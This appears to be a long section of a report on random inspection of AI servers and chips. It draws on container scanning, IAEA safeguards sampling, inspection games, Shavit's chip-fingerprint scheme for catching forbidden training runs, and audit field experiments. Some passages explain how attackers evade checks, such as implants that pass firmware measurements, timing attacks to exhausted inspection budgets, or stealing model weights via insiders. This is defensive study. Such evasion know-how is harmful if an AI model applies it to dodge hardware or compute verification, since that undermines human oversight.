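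The mandate is still in the U.S. Code, with its original date of July 2012. Ports are far from scanning every container, so the department has presumably kept renewing the extension. In 2018, Congress ordered the department to ask for proposals for better scanning technology at least every five years. The order covers domestic ports and lasts until the department assesses the risk of every container and scans all the high-risk ones, which is a much easier goal than scanning every container abroad.

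### What full scanning would cost

In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates for Congress, compared five options in *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*. The table gives their ten-year costs. The last three are on top of the $1.3 billion that CBP would spend anyway to image about 5% of containers.

| Option | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Scan and image everything at all 453 foreign ports | $22–32 billion |
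| Scan and image everything at the 121 busiest foreign ports | $12–22 billion |
| Image 10% on arrival in the United States | $1–2 billion extra |
| Image everything at all 74 US ports | $4–8 billion extra |
| Image everything at the 32 busiest US ports | $4–7 billion extra |

The 121 busiest foreign ports load 97% of US-bound containers. Leaving out the other 332 ports would save about $10 billion, but shippers would have to send the remaining 3% of containers through one of the equipped ports. Other countries might also demand that the United States scan its exports in return, which would raise the cost of the first option to between $37 billion and $63 billion.

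Moving the work to American ports saves much more. Imaging every container there would cost about $40 to $70 each, including the money CBP already spends, compared with $80 to $220 for the overseas options. The US-port estimate assumes about 12 million containers a year, growing at 2.5%, or roughly 134 million over the decade. But a weapon could explode in an American port before anyone examined the container.

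Whether scanning every container is worth the cost depends heavily on how likely an attack is. Suppose imaging every container would stop an attack that the present system would miss, and that an attack would cost between $58 billion and $1 trillion. By a rough calculation, scanning at every foreign port would then pay for itself if the chance of such an attack over ten years exceeded a threshold between 2% and 55%. For imaging at every US port, the threshold is between 0.4% and 14%, assuming the weapon doesn't explode before it is scanned. CBP considers an attack by container unlikely, but nobody can measure the likelihood well enough to settle the argument.

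### Choosing containers by risk

In practice, CBP checks every arriving container with radiation detectors, which are cheap to use, and reserves the more expensive imaging for the few containers it considers high risk. Carriers and importers must send details of the cargo at least 24 hours before loading, and software called the Automated Targeting System uses these details to give each shipment a risk score.

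Some checks still happen abroad. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) reports that 61 foreign ports had joined the Container Security Initiative by September 2024. CBP staff there ask local customs officers to scan suspicious containers. If the officers refuse to open a container after a worrying scan, CBP can keep it off the ship or flag it for examination on arrival. CBP also scans every container at a few places where the threat is high and traffic is light. FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it’s time to inspect all inbound* named two in 2016, Aqaba in Jordan and Port Qasim.

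Selecting containers by risk can work far better than selecting them at random, or worse. Suppose one container holds a shielded weapon, CBP images 2% of all containers, and imaging has s = 0.8. Random selection gives d = 1.6%. If the risk score has a 50% chance of putting the weapon's container in the top 2%, d rises to 40%. But if the smugglers know how to get a low score, d falls to zero. They might do this by hiding the weapon in the cargo of a company in CBP's trusted-trader programme, whose members receive fewer examinations in return for better security.

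Outsiders can't tell which of these figures is most accurate. In 2025, GAO found that the department had not fully assessed whether its approach to maritime cargo works. In *Border Security*, Benedict (2026) testified for GAO that one of CBP's targets since 2015 has been to inspect 100% of high-risk commercial vehicles and containers, but that the agency never clearly defined "high-risk" for that target and doesn't report results against it.

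Imaging a random sample of low-scoring containers would help CBP measure what the risk scores miss. This would work reasonably well for drugs, which turn up often enough to count. It would reveal little about nuclear weapons, because GAO knew of no case in which anyone had shipped one by container.

### The argument over the mandate

The best technical argument for the mandate is that the present system could miss a shielded weapon. A radiation detector may not pick it up, and most containers never go through an imaging machine, so finding it depends on the risk score flagging the right container. Imaging every container would remove that dependence. It would also reveal more ordinary contraband, as CBO points out.

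The mandate's political supporters mostly argued that the department wasn't trying hard enough. In 2010, three House Democrats demanded a port-by-port list of the obstacles, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Congressmen Set Aug. 17 Date for DHS to Spell Out Barriers* (2010). At a hearing in 2016, Representative Janice Hahn, whose district included the port of Long Beach, insisted that fast enough technology already existed and that manufacturers wouldn't invest in better machines while the department kept dismissing the idea. Her point about investment is plausible, because a firm has little reason to develop a scanner for a rule that the government postpones every two years.

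Todd Owen of CBP replied that he had never seen an X-ray system that could find anomalies without a human operator. He also thought the ten imaging machines at Los Angeles and Long Beach combined couldn't inspect thousands of containers a day. FreightWaves describes a new machine that handled about 20 containers an hour, a speed similar to others on the market. At that speed, ten machines could process 4,800 a day if they never stopped, so the ports may instead have lacked people to read the images and space for the trucks. CBP has since worked on software to find anomalies, but the Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that it wasn't yet in use.

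Critics also argued that scanning every container would weaken the search for dangerous cargo by taking staff away from it. The pilot provides some support for this, as GAO found that the scanning programme made the host government at one port less willing to help inspect the containers CBP had flagged. Foreign governments had little reason to pay, since the main benefit went to the United States. In 2008, World Customs Organization members unanimously endorsed a resolution warning that the mandate would harm trade, and the European Parliament called for its repeal.

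Senator Tom Coburn accepted that 100% might not be achievable but wanted something better than "two to four percent scanning", as SecurityInfoWatch reported. He also asked whether CBP could detect contraband slipped into a container between the foreign port and the United States. A scan before loading can't detect anything added later, just as an X-ray at a server factory can't detect anything added after the server leaves.

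### A border without foreign ports

The US has also been slow to expand scanning at its own land crossings, where it doesn't need the foreign consent that was such an obstacle to the container mandate. A law passed in 2021 required CBP to plan for scanning every car, truck and freight train entering by land by 2027. Benedict reports that scanning rose only from 2% to 8% of cars and from 16% to 27% of trucks between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. CBP didn't expect to finish its planned installations until December 2029.

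Building work was one reason. The estimated cost of installing each truck scanner rose from $1.3 million in 2020 to $4.1 million in 2023, and then to between $4.2 million and $9.7 million for installations still unfinished. All four field offices GAO consulted sometimes had too few staff to use their machines fully. The large machines were available 90% of the time on average, below the target of 95%. CBP left three of the busiest car crossings out of its plan because they had no room for the equipment in front of the inspection booths. In June 2026, according to MeriTalk, Senator Maggie Hassan was still asking CBP to explain its plans.

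Trains are the exception, as CBP imaged about 98% of rail cars in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trains have to follow the track, and CBP's plan for full scanning needed only 32 rail machines, compared with 402 for cars and trucks. The same figures put the rates for cars and trucks at 1% and 15%, lower than Benedict does. CBP may count scans in more than one way, so the 2% for sea containers is also approximate.

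### How far the comparison with AI servers holds

The table compares full scanning of containers with X-raying the example delivery of 12,500 servers. The server figures are the earlier illustrative assumptions.

| | Shipping containers | AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | About 12 million a year | 12,500, then replacement parts |
| Places to inspect | 453 foreign ports | One loading dock |
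| Cheap test for all | Radiation detection | Attestation |
| Expensive test for some | Imaging | X-ray |
| Time per unit | 3–5 minutes for both tests | 4 hours for the X-ray |
| Cost per unit | $80–220 for both tests | $1,484 for the X-ray, plus equipment |

Container scanning and server inspection each have a cheap test that can cover everything but has a known blind spot, and a better test that is too slow for routine use. Both can create queues that cost more than the inspections. But a server buyer who pays for inspection also benefits from it, and needs no foreign government's consent. X-raying every server would add only about 1% to the price of the delivery, according to the earlier cost estimates. The buyer can also keep 18 scanners busy in one building, whereas the container mandate needs equipment in hundreds of places, where it would often stand idle.

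The land crossings suggest that owning the loading dock is not enough. A buyer also needs floor space, power, technicians and spare capacity for breakdowns. These are much easier to include in the design than to add during construction. If every server has to pass through one inspection area to reach the racks, the loading dock is more like a railway line than a busy border crossing. If there are several entrances, or contractors can deliver straight to the data hall, some servers will probably miss inspection.

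Inspecting servers at an integrator's factory is more like scanning containers at a foreign port, because the premises and staff belong to someone else, who wants to ship quickly. When a group of terminal operators offered to run the scanners at their own ports, CBP officials objected because they doubted that operators with that incentive would review the results carefully. A buyer who lets an integrator take the X-rays should have its own staff read them.

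Customs officers look for radioactive material, heavy shielding or cargo that doesn't match the paperwork. An implant in a server may be harder to recognise, so a server X-ray could have a much lower s than a container image.

The SL5 draft security standard for AI calls for inspecting all critical hardware. An operator that can't comply will probably ask for an exemption, as the department did with the container mandate, and the exemption may last for years.

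Neither kind of inspection covers every route. CBO notes that smugglers could use trucks, trains, tunnels, yachts or aircraft instead, and that more container scanning would make these routes more attractive. Someone who wants a model's weights could likewise hack the network remotely or bribe an administrator. Attackers may not always switch routes; the section on field experiments covers how often offenders do. But the buyer should still compare the routes before paying for more X-rays, because extra scans are poor value if one administrator can copy the weights unnoticed.

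## Nuclear safeguards: random inspection of an opponent who plans around it

Nuclear inspectors rely on random samples instead of measuring everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its opponent, if there is one, is the government under inspection, which controls the building and the records, watches the inspectors arrive and may have years to plan around them.

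### How the agency chooses a sample

The calculation starts with how much material it takes to make a bomb. The IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief has to empty four cans to collect 8 kilograms, so k = 4. If the cans held half a kilogram each, k would be 16. The agency then calculates

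n = N × (1 − β^(1/k))

and rounds up. β is the chance of a miss that the agency accepts, so d = 1 − β if the test is perfect. This is the same approximation as the one used earlier for servers. The glossary lists three common targets for d, which the table applies to the illustrative store and to the delivery of 12,500 servers.

| Target d | 1,000 cans, k = 4 | 1,000 cans, k = 16 | 12,500 servers, k = 5 |
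|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 55 | 14 | 546 |
| 50% (medium) | 160 | 43 | 1,619 |
| 90% (high) | 438 | 135 | 4,614 |

The approximate sample size calculation is good enough. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that, in every case that matters for safeguards, the exact calculation gives the same sample size or up to three fewer items.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats all items as equally heavy. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that weights generally vary to some extent. If a few of the 1,000 cans hold 4 kilograms, a thief who knows which cans these are needs to take only two. The sample of 438 then gives d = 68% instead of 90%. The problem is worse in AI clusters, where one management server may be worth more to a spy than thousands of compute servers.

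The agency has one big advantage over a server buyer. Physics sets a smallest k that matters, because a thief who takes much less than a significant quantity can't make a bomb. An attacker who tampers with servers faces no similar minimum and can alter just one.

### Quick tests and precise ones

A thief might take a little from many cans instead of emptying a few. The glossary therefore distinguishes gross defects, where most or all of the material is missing, from partial defects, where a fraction remains, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. A quick radiation reading might expose an empty can, but finding a can that is 5% short takes a precise measurement.

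The agency handles this with "nested" sampling plans, which divide one sample among two or three methods and use the most precise method as little as possible. The next table shows why this can work for the 1,000 cans, assuming each test always detects a loss of the listed size or larger.

| How the thief takes 8 kg | Cans affected, k | Cans to test for d = 90% | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from each can | 4 | 438 | Quick |
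| Half of each can | 8 | 251 | More precise |
| 5% of each can | 80 | 29 | Most precise |

Inspectors could draw 438 cans at random and use the most precise and expensive test on 29 of them, the middle test on 222 and the quick test on the other 187. Few cans need the most precise test because a thief who takes less from each can has to steal from more of them.

Implants don't follow this rule, because a modified chip is harder to find than an extra circuit board but doesn't require the attacker to alter more servers. A buyer who copied the nuclear plan by looking quickly at many servers and X-raying 29 would have almost no chance of finding a subtle implant present in only one server.

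### Visits at short notice

For routine inspections, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. A government could use that time to hide a theft. The glossary's concealment methods include falsified records, obstacles that delay inspectors, and dummy fuel assemblies in place of missing ones, much like the dummy servers in the alleged smuggling scheme. A government could also borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave. To catch this, the agency can inspect two or more plants at once.

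The IAEA can also carry out some routine inspections without notice. At fuel fabrication plants it uses short-notice random inspections, which depend on a "mailbox" to which the operator submits data about the plant's operations in near real time, before learning whether an inspector will visit. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and compare the material with the declarations. An operator who has removed material must either declare the loss or submit a false record and risk an inspector finding the discrepancy.

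Lu and Teichmann argue in *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* that a random scheme can meet set targets for detection and timing while using inspectors more efficiently and disrupting the plant less. They expect part of the improvement to come from unpredictability.

An AI laboratory could use the mailbox idea at an integrator's factory. Each evening, the integrator would send the serial numbers and internal photographs of the servers it had finished to a record it couldn't edit afterwards. The laboratory's inspectors would arrive on randomly chosen days and select servers from the latest batch to inspect. If they came on one working day in ten, most batches would leave without an inspection, but nobody on the factory floor would know in advance which ones. The laboratory would still need the on-site sample described earlier.

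The IAEA glossary lists deterrence through "the risk of early detection" as an objective of safeguards, but describes it as "essentially non-quantifiable". *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on verification, examines whether deterrence can be quantified. Game theory can quantify it, but only if the inspector knows the opponent's gains and losses.

### When an attack stops paying

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an opponent who decides whether to cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to arms control studies in the 1960s. The field has been linked to nuclear safeguards for decades, and the IAEA thanks Avenhaus in its statistical manual (IAEA, 1982).

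In the simplest version, an attacker gains G if the attack goes undetected and loses L if inspectors find it. Staying away brings neither gain nor loss. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − d, so on average it brings

(1 − d) × G − d × L

The expected payoff from cheating is negative when the probability of detection, d, is greater than G/(G + L). This threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. If the loss from getting caught is nine times the gain from success (L = 9G), the threshold is 10%. If the loss is a quarter of the gain (L = G/4), it is 80%.

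The table shows how many inspections it takes to reach each threshold in the delivery of 12,500 servers. The attacker breaks even at the threshold, so the buyer needs slightly more inspections than listed.

| Loss if caught | Threshold for d | n if k = 1, s = 1 | n if k = 1, s = 0.8 | n if k = 5, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 9G | 10% | 1,250 | 1,563 | about 260 |
| L = G | 50% | 6,250 | 7,813 | about 1,620 |
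| L = G/4 | 80% | 10,000 | 12,500 | about 3,440 |

In the first row, a perfect test on 1,250 servers would miss a single altered server 90% of the time, but the attack still wouldn't be worth making. By the earlier estimates, X-raying 1,250 servers with two scanners would cost about $3.9 million, compared with $36.6 million for the whole delivery. But if the attacker isn't deterred, the buyer has a 10% chance of catching the attack.

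An implant that works only half the time halves G, which lowers the threshold. If preparing the attack has a cost, C, that the attacker can't recover, the threshold becomes (G − C)/(G + L). When L equals G and C is one-fifth of G, this lowers the threshold from 50% to 40%.

False alarms can raise the threshold if the supplier is the possible attacker, because an honest supplier might be punished anyway. Suppose L = 9G, and inspectors wrongly condemn an honest supplier 10% of the time, with the same loss L. An honest supplier then has an expected loss of 0.9G, so d has to exceed 19% instead of 10% to make cheating the worse choice.

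### If neither side moves first

The threshold is the amount of inspection needed to deter an attack, but the buyer also wants to avoid paying for inspections when there is no attack. Suppose that for each delivery the buyer either X-rays everything, for $30 million, or inspects nothing, and that the X-rays never miss an implant. An undetected attack costs the buyer $350 million. A detected attack costs $50 million in delay and investigation, in addition to the X-rays. The attacker gains $10 million if the attack succeeds and loses $90 million if caught. These figures are illustrative.

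| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer X-rays everything | Buyer −$30m, attacker 0 | Buyer −$80m, attacker −$90m |
| Buyer inspects nothing | Buyer 0, attacker 0 | Buyer −$350m, attacker +$10m |

No cell in the table is stable. If the buyer always inspects, the attacker stays away, so the buyer has no reason to keep paying for X-rays. But if the buyer stops inspecting, the attacker has a reason to attack, which gives the buyer a reason to inspect again.

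In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own plan, and here that requires both to act at random. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes such a mixed equilibrium as typical of inspection games. The buyer must inspect a fraction G/(G + L) of deliveries, or 10%, to make the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking. X-rays cost $30 million and save $270 million net when there is an attack, so the attacker must attack at a rate of 30/(30 + 270), or 10%, to make the buyer indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

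The buyer's expected cost is then $35 million per delivery, more than the $30 million it would cost to X-ray everything and deter every attack.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's costs. If the attacker's penalty doubled to $180 million, the buyer could cut its inspection rate to about 5%, but the attacker would still attack 10% of the time. Lowering the cost of the X-rays to $15 million would reduce the attack rate to 5%.

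### Announcing the inspection rate

The buyer can do much better by announcing a random inspection rate and sticking to it. If the attacker believes that the buyer will X-ray slightly more than 10% of deliveries, the attack has a negative expected value, so the attacker does not attempt it. The buyer pays $30 million about one time in ten, so its expected cost is just over $3 million instead of $35 million.

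The inspection rate has barely changed, but the attacker now responds to a fixed policy, so the buyer no longer has to be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that announcing the policy improves the inspector's position in a broad class of games, as long as the inspector prefers lawful behaviour to a violation at the announced rate. The inspected party's expected payoff stays the same. Avenhaus and colleagues call this tactic inspector leadership. A cheat can't use it, because a party obliged to obey the rules can't openly announce a plan to break them.

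In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) extend the idea to repeated inspections that can produce false alarms. They assume that the inspector tells the inspected party its procedures beforehand, and conclude that the inspected party will comply under reasonable assumptions.

The announcement is hard to make believable. If it works, years may pass without an attack, and every inspection will look like a waste of $30 million. An attacker who expects the buyer to cancel the inspections has no reason to be deterred. The buyer could make cancellation harder by paying an outside laboratory in advance, or by requiring its board to approve any missed inspection. The random draw should also be open to checking, and von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another device with verifiable probabilities.

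A fixed inspection budget also lets an opponent who can count visits wait until they run out and then cheat safely. Suppose L = 9G and an inspector has one visit to use over 12 months. In von Stengel's model, the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with probability 1/21, or about 5%, and to raise the probability each month until the visit happens. Even against this plan, the opponent can expect to gain about 0.52G.

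If the inspector instead draws separately each month, with a 10% chance of a visit, the average is 1.2 visits a year, hardly more than before, but a visit in March doesn't make April any safer for a cheat. The expected gain from cheating is zero in every month, and at a rate slightly above 10% it is negative. The inspector needs a budget that can cover an unlucky run of visits.

This gives the buyer some guidance on what to make public.

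| Fact | Publish or keep secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum d, and the k it applies to | Publish, if it is high enough to deter | An attacker can't respond to an unknown risk |
| Any unit can be selected | Publish | Nobody should expect a safe target |
| How the random draw works | Publish | Suppliers can check that it is fair, and it stays unpredictable |
| Selected units and dates of visits | Keep secret until inspectors have custody | Somebody could swap or clean up a unit |
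| Inspections left in the budget | Keep secret | An attacker could wait until they run out |
| Some of the test methods, and all known blind spots | Keep secret | An attacker could design around them |
| Total inspections completed | Publish afterwards | This shows that the buyer keeps its promise |

The nuclear agency similarly publishes the sampling formula and the usual targets for d in its glossary, but keeps its detailed plan for each country and its yearly schedule of activities internal.

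A buyer that can afford only a rate below the threshold has less reason to publish it, because an attacker would learn from it that the attack is worthwhile. Exaggerating the rate might deter attackers for a while. But suppliers and technicians see how many servers inspectors open, and once the exaggeration was exposed, the buyer's later announcements would lose credibility.

### Airport patrols and tests for hardware Trojans

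In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a scheduling program developed at the University of Southern California. It chooses where to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and when to send dog patrols to each terminal. Its model assumes that attackers can watch the police for weeks before choosing a target. The police therefore commit to a set of probabilities, and the attackers respond to them without knowing the day's schedule.

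ARMOR gives more valuable targets a higher chance of a patrol, but keeps the schedule random so that watching it doesn't reveal a safe time to attack. The same principle applies to servers. Suppose L is $90 million, and a successful implant is worth $100 million in a management server but only $10 million in a compute server. The thresholds are then about 53% for management servers and 10% for compute servers. With 100 management servers and 12,500 compute servers, the buyer needs about 1,303 perfect inspections to reach both thresholds against an attacker who alters one server. Applying the higher rate to all 12,600 servers would take about 6,632.

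The airport example shows that a police force can use such a schedule in daily work, but attacks on a single airport are too rare to measure how many the schedule prevented. Its calculated advantage over a uniform random schedule depends on estimates of what each target is worth to an attacker.

Researchers have also applied game theory to testing chips for hardware Trojans, the malicious circuit changes described earlier. In these models, an attacker chooses which type of Trojan to insert and a tester with limited time chooses which types to look for. Suppose the attacker gains 3 from an undetected Trojan A, gains 1 from an undetected Trojan B, and loses 3 if caught. The tester has time to look for only one of them on each chip. If the tester always looks for A, the attacker can safely use B. If the tester randomly looks for A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the attacker loses 0.6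 on average with either Trojan.

If the attacker loses only 1 when caught, no mix of tests deters the attack. The tester does best by looking for A two-thirds of the time, but the attacker still gains one-third on average.

These results are calculated from assumed payoffs. The earlier chip experiment with added checking circuits measured detection, but it couldn't measure whether a real attacker would be deterred. A buyer can use a Trojan game to divide laboratory time among tests, provided it has separately measured how well each test works.

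### Sampling AI chips under an agreement

The same sampling methods could help police limits on AI training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for a government or international body to check whether a chip owner has trained a larger model than the rules allow. As in nuclear safeguards, the party suspected of breaking the rules owns the equipment being inspected.

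Each chip's firmware would interrupt its work at random moments, about once every ten days on average, and record a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would have to keep training records to account for every fingerprint. Inspectors would draw chips at random from a complete list, then visit them or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for physical tampering with the recording system. One chip with an unexplained fingerprint would be enough to expose a forbidden training run.

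Here, N is the owner's total number of chips and k is the number used in the forbidden run. A chip that worked on the run for 30 days has a 95% chance of having recorded at least one fingerprint, so the sensitivity, s, is 95%. The next table gives Shavit's figures for an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100s and a target d of 90%. The first three rows cover language models released between 2020 and 2022, and the others are projections.

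| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in a year, k | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla | 19 | 13,300 |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 |
| Chinchilla scaled up to 280 billion weights | 314 | 771 |
| Chinchilla scaled up to 1 trillion weights | 4,030 | 60 |

Large training runs are easy to catch because they need many chips. The owner could use fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more months to find one of those chips. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

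Shavit also estimates the staff needed to watch ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run the size of the 280-billion-weight model's would take about 232,000 inspections a year. At an assumed 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that means 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 active nuclear inspectors in 2021. If properly searching one chip for tampering took an inspector a full day, the programme would need more than 1,000 people.

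Catching the largest runs would take far fewer inspections. Suppose a forbidden run used 100,000 H100s, as many as the original Colossus cluster, for three months. With ten million H100s in the world, about 970 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching it.

These numbers depend on a system that Shavit presents as a high-level design with several unsolved technical problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The firmware can't yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would need exemptions. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a fingerprint recorded before the run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation.

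As with servers, sampling can't detect a forbidden run that used only chips missing from the inspectors' list. Shavit therefore proposes tracking chips from the few factories that make them. Several owners might also contribute a few chips each to one run, so inspectors would have to treat all the owners' chips as a single fleet.

Shavit expects physical inspection to reveal most tampering with the recording system, because such attacks usually damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how often inspections detect tampering that a government has designed to pass them.

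### Unknown payoffs and repeated attempts

The buyer can calculate the deterrence threshold precisely only if it knows G and L, which it usually won't. Suppose it thinks L is equally likely to be 9G or G/4. Raising d to just over 10% would deter an attacker with L = 9G. Raising it further to 79% would catch many more attacks but would not deter an attacker with L = G/4, whose threshold is 80%. Small errors in the estimates matter most near a threshold, so a buyer who believes 10% is enough should probably aim well above it.

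L may also be close to zero. An attacker who tampers with a parcel in transit might lose only the implant if nobody can trace it back to them. If that loss is 1% of G, the threshold is 99%. Better investigation would then improve deterrence more than extra inspections, because it would raise L. The next section discusses how much a state loses when it is identified.

Real attackers may not calculate expected values. An intelligence agency might overestimate its ability to hide an implant, or a manager might approve an operation because someone else would bear the consequences of failure. If the attacker believes that d is half its true value, a threshold of 10% requires a true d of 20%. Mistakes can also help the buyer, since a cautious agency may avoid an operation that would be worthwhile under the model. Shavit assumes an opponent that will break the rules only if it can still appear to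 comply, which wouldn't describe a government that no longer cares about appearances.

Repeated attempts are a problem when the attacker needs only one success and loses little from each failure. Even with d = 90%, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a 52% chance that at least one gets through. In von Stengel's game, the first detected violation ends play because an identified violator is assumed to face much tighter surveillance. Similarly, a buyer who finds an implant can open every server in the delivery. But an attacker who remains unidentified can try again on a later delivery or on a different laboratory that doesn't know about the first attempt.

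## Field experiments on random audits: how much they deter

In the inspection game, an attacker stays away once the detection probability d passes the threshold G/(G + L). Real people rarely know d and may not make this calculation. Economists have used randomly assigned audits to measure how people respond.

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran such an experiment on road projects in Indonesian villages. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used a public lottery that selects Brazilian municipalities for audit. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied workplaces in California. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied income tax in Denmark. The table's ranges for Indonesia and Brazil come from the published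 standard errors.

| Setting | Comparison | Effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, village roads | 283 villages certain of an audit, 325 with about a 4% chance | Missing spending 8.5 percentage points lower | −0.1 to 17.1 points |
| Brazil, municipalities | 983 audits, of places audited before and places new to it | 7.9% fewer corrupt acts after a past audit | 2.4% to 13.4% |
| California, workplaces | 409 randomly inspected, 409 similar ones not inspected | 9.4% fewer injuries | 2.1% to 17.7% |
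| Denmark, taxpayers | Over 40,000 people, half of them audited, then random warning letters | Audits and letters both affected self-reported income | Statistically significant |

### The threat of a future audit

Each Indonesian village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, at a typical cost of about $8,900. After the villages had set their budgets but before work began, some learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them. Olken's engineers later dug ten holes in each road to measure the materials, checked local prices and wages, and compared the results with the village's accounts. They also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft.

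In villages without the audit threat, 27.7% of the reported road spending was missing. In villages with the threat, 19.2% was missing, a reduction of about 30%. The range in the table for this reduction just includes zero, but a broader measure that adds culverts and retaining walls fell by 9.1 percentage points, with a range that excludes zero. One version of the calculation, which in effect drops part of the sample, gives a fall of only 4.8 points for the roads.

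The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the effect. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. In a first round during construction, auditors had visited one village in each subdistrict to show that they were real, and Olken found no significant difference between those villages and the ones that had only been warned.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money still went missing. The auditors recorded problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, such as missing receipts, which rarely proves theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare. In this report's terms, the agency inspected every unit (n = N), but its sensitivity for provable theft was low and anyone it caught faced a small loss L. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years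 and so had more to lose.

A server buyer's chance of inspecting any given machine would usually be much lower than the near-certain audits tested in Indonesia. The closest test of a lower audit risk is a Brazilian experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, summarised by Avis and colleagues. In 2009, the audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The proportional reduction from a one-in-four chance of an audit was therefore roughly two-thirds of that from near-certain audits in Indonesia. The countries and measures differ too much to estimate from these two results how deterrence changes with audit risk, but the results are encouraging for anyone who can inspect only part of a fleet.

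In Denmark, letters warning of a high probability of audit also brought in substantial extra tax, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the working paper.

None of these results shows the sudden stop that the inspection game predicts at the threshold. They can still be consistent with the game: if each mayor or village head has a different G and L, a rise in d pushes a few more of them over their own thresholds, and total corruption falls gradually. A server buyer facing one or two capable attackers wouldn't see this gradual decline, because it either deters them or doesn't, and the experiments don't show which will happen.

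### The experience of a past audit

Brazil chose municipalities for audit by lottery, so those in the same state faced the same chance of another audit whether or not they had already had one. This makes it possible to separate the effect of having been audited from the effect of the threat of an audit. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in municipalities that had been audited before than in those that had not.

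The exact odds of an audit were hard for mayors to know, because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year and the chance of an audit during a mayor's term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4% depending on the state. Avis and colleagues argue that mayors therefore learned about the risk from past audits, including those nearby. Their best evidence is that each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5% in municipalities with an AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

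An inspection programme that nobody hears about is therefore likely to deter very little. If a laboratory finds an implant and does not disclose it, only the attacker behind it has any chance to learn from the failure.

In Brazil, the effect was about the same whether the previous audit was one term ago or longer. According to Avis and colleagues' summary of research in Puerto Rico, audits published just before an election there reduced corruption only temporarily. They point out that Brazilian mayors couldn't anticipate their audits because the selection was random.

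Mayors also faced a legal risk, since a past audit made a police crackdown or a conviction for corruption about 20% more likely. In Avis and colleagues' model of mayors and voters, fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption, though that figure depends on how the model represents beliefs and elections.

The California result is weaker evidence about deterrence. The state chose workplaces at random, but Levine and colleagues didn't have the full list from which it drew them, so they compared each inspected workplace with a similar uninspected one. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. And injuries may have fallen because inspectors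 pointed out hazards that employers were happy to fix, an effect that wouldn't apply to a spy who had deliberately put an implant in a switch.

### Switching to what the auditors don't check

Indonesia's auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not whether the workers were related to the people in charge. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. These are large changes, since only 30% of households had such work on average, but their exact size is uncertain (the standard errors are 3.4 and 6.0 points).

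Olken leans towards thinking that jobs for relatives replaced some of the stolen money. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. But an official facing an audit might have hired relatives because he trusted them to work harder, and Olken calls the evidence suggestive, not definitive. Even if the jobs did replace some of the theft, the villages gained something, because a job for a relative was probably worth less to the official than the missing gravel.

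Even without an extra audit, cheats chose methods that the easiest checks would miss. In the villages outside the audit programme, reported prices were almost exactly right, and nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities. Anyone can check the price of sand by asking a supplier, but measuring how much sand is in a road requires digging into it. An implant that leaves every firmware measurement unchanged likewise evades an easy check.

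Avis and colleagues looked for switching in Brazil and didn't find it. Past audits didn't change the mix of embezzlement, procurement fraud and inflated invoices, or move spending towards sectors with less corruption. When a second audit covered more of the same sectors as the first, it didn't find less corruption, though that estimate is very imprecise.

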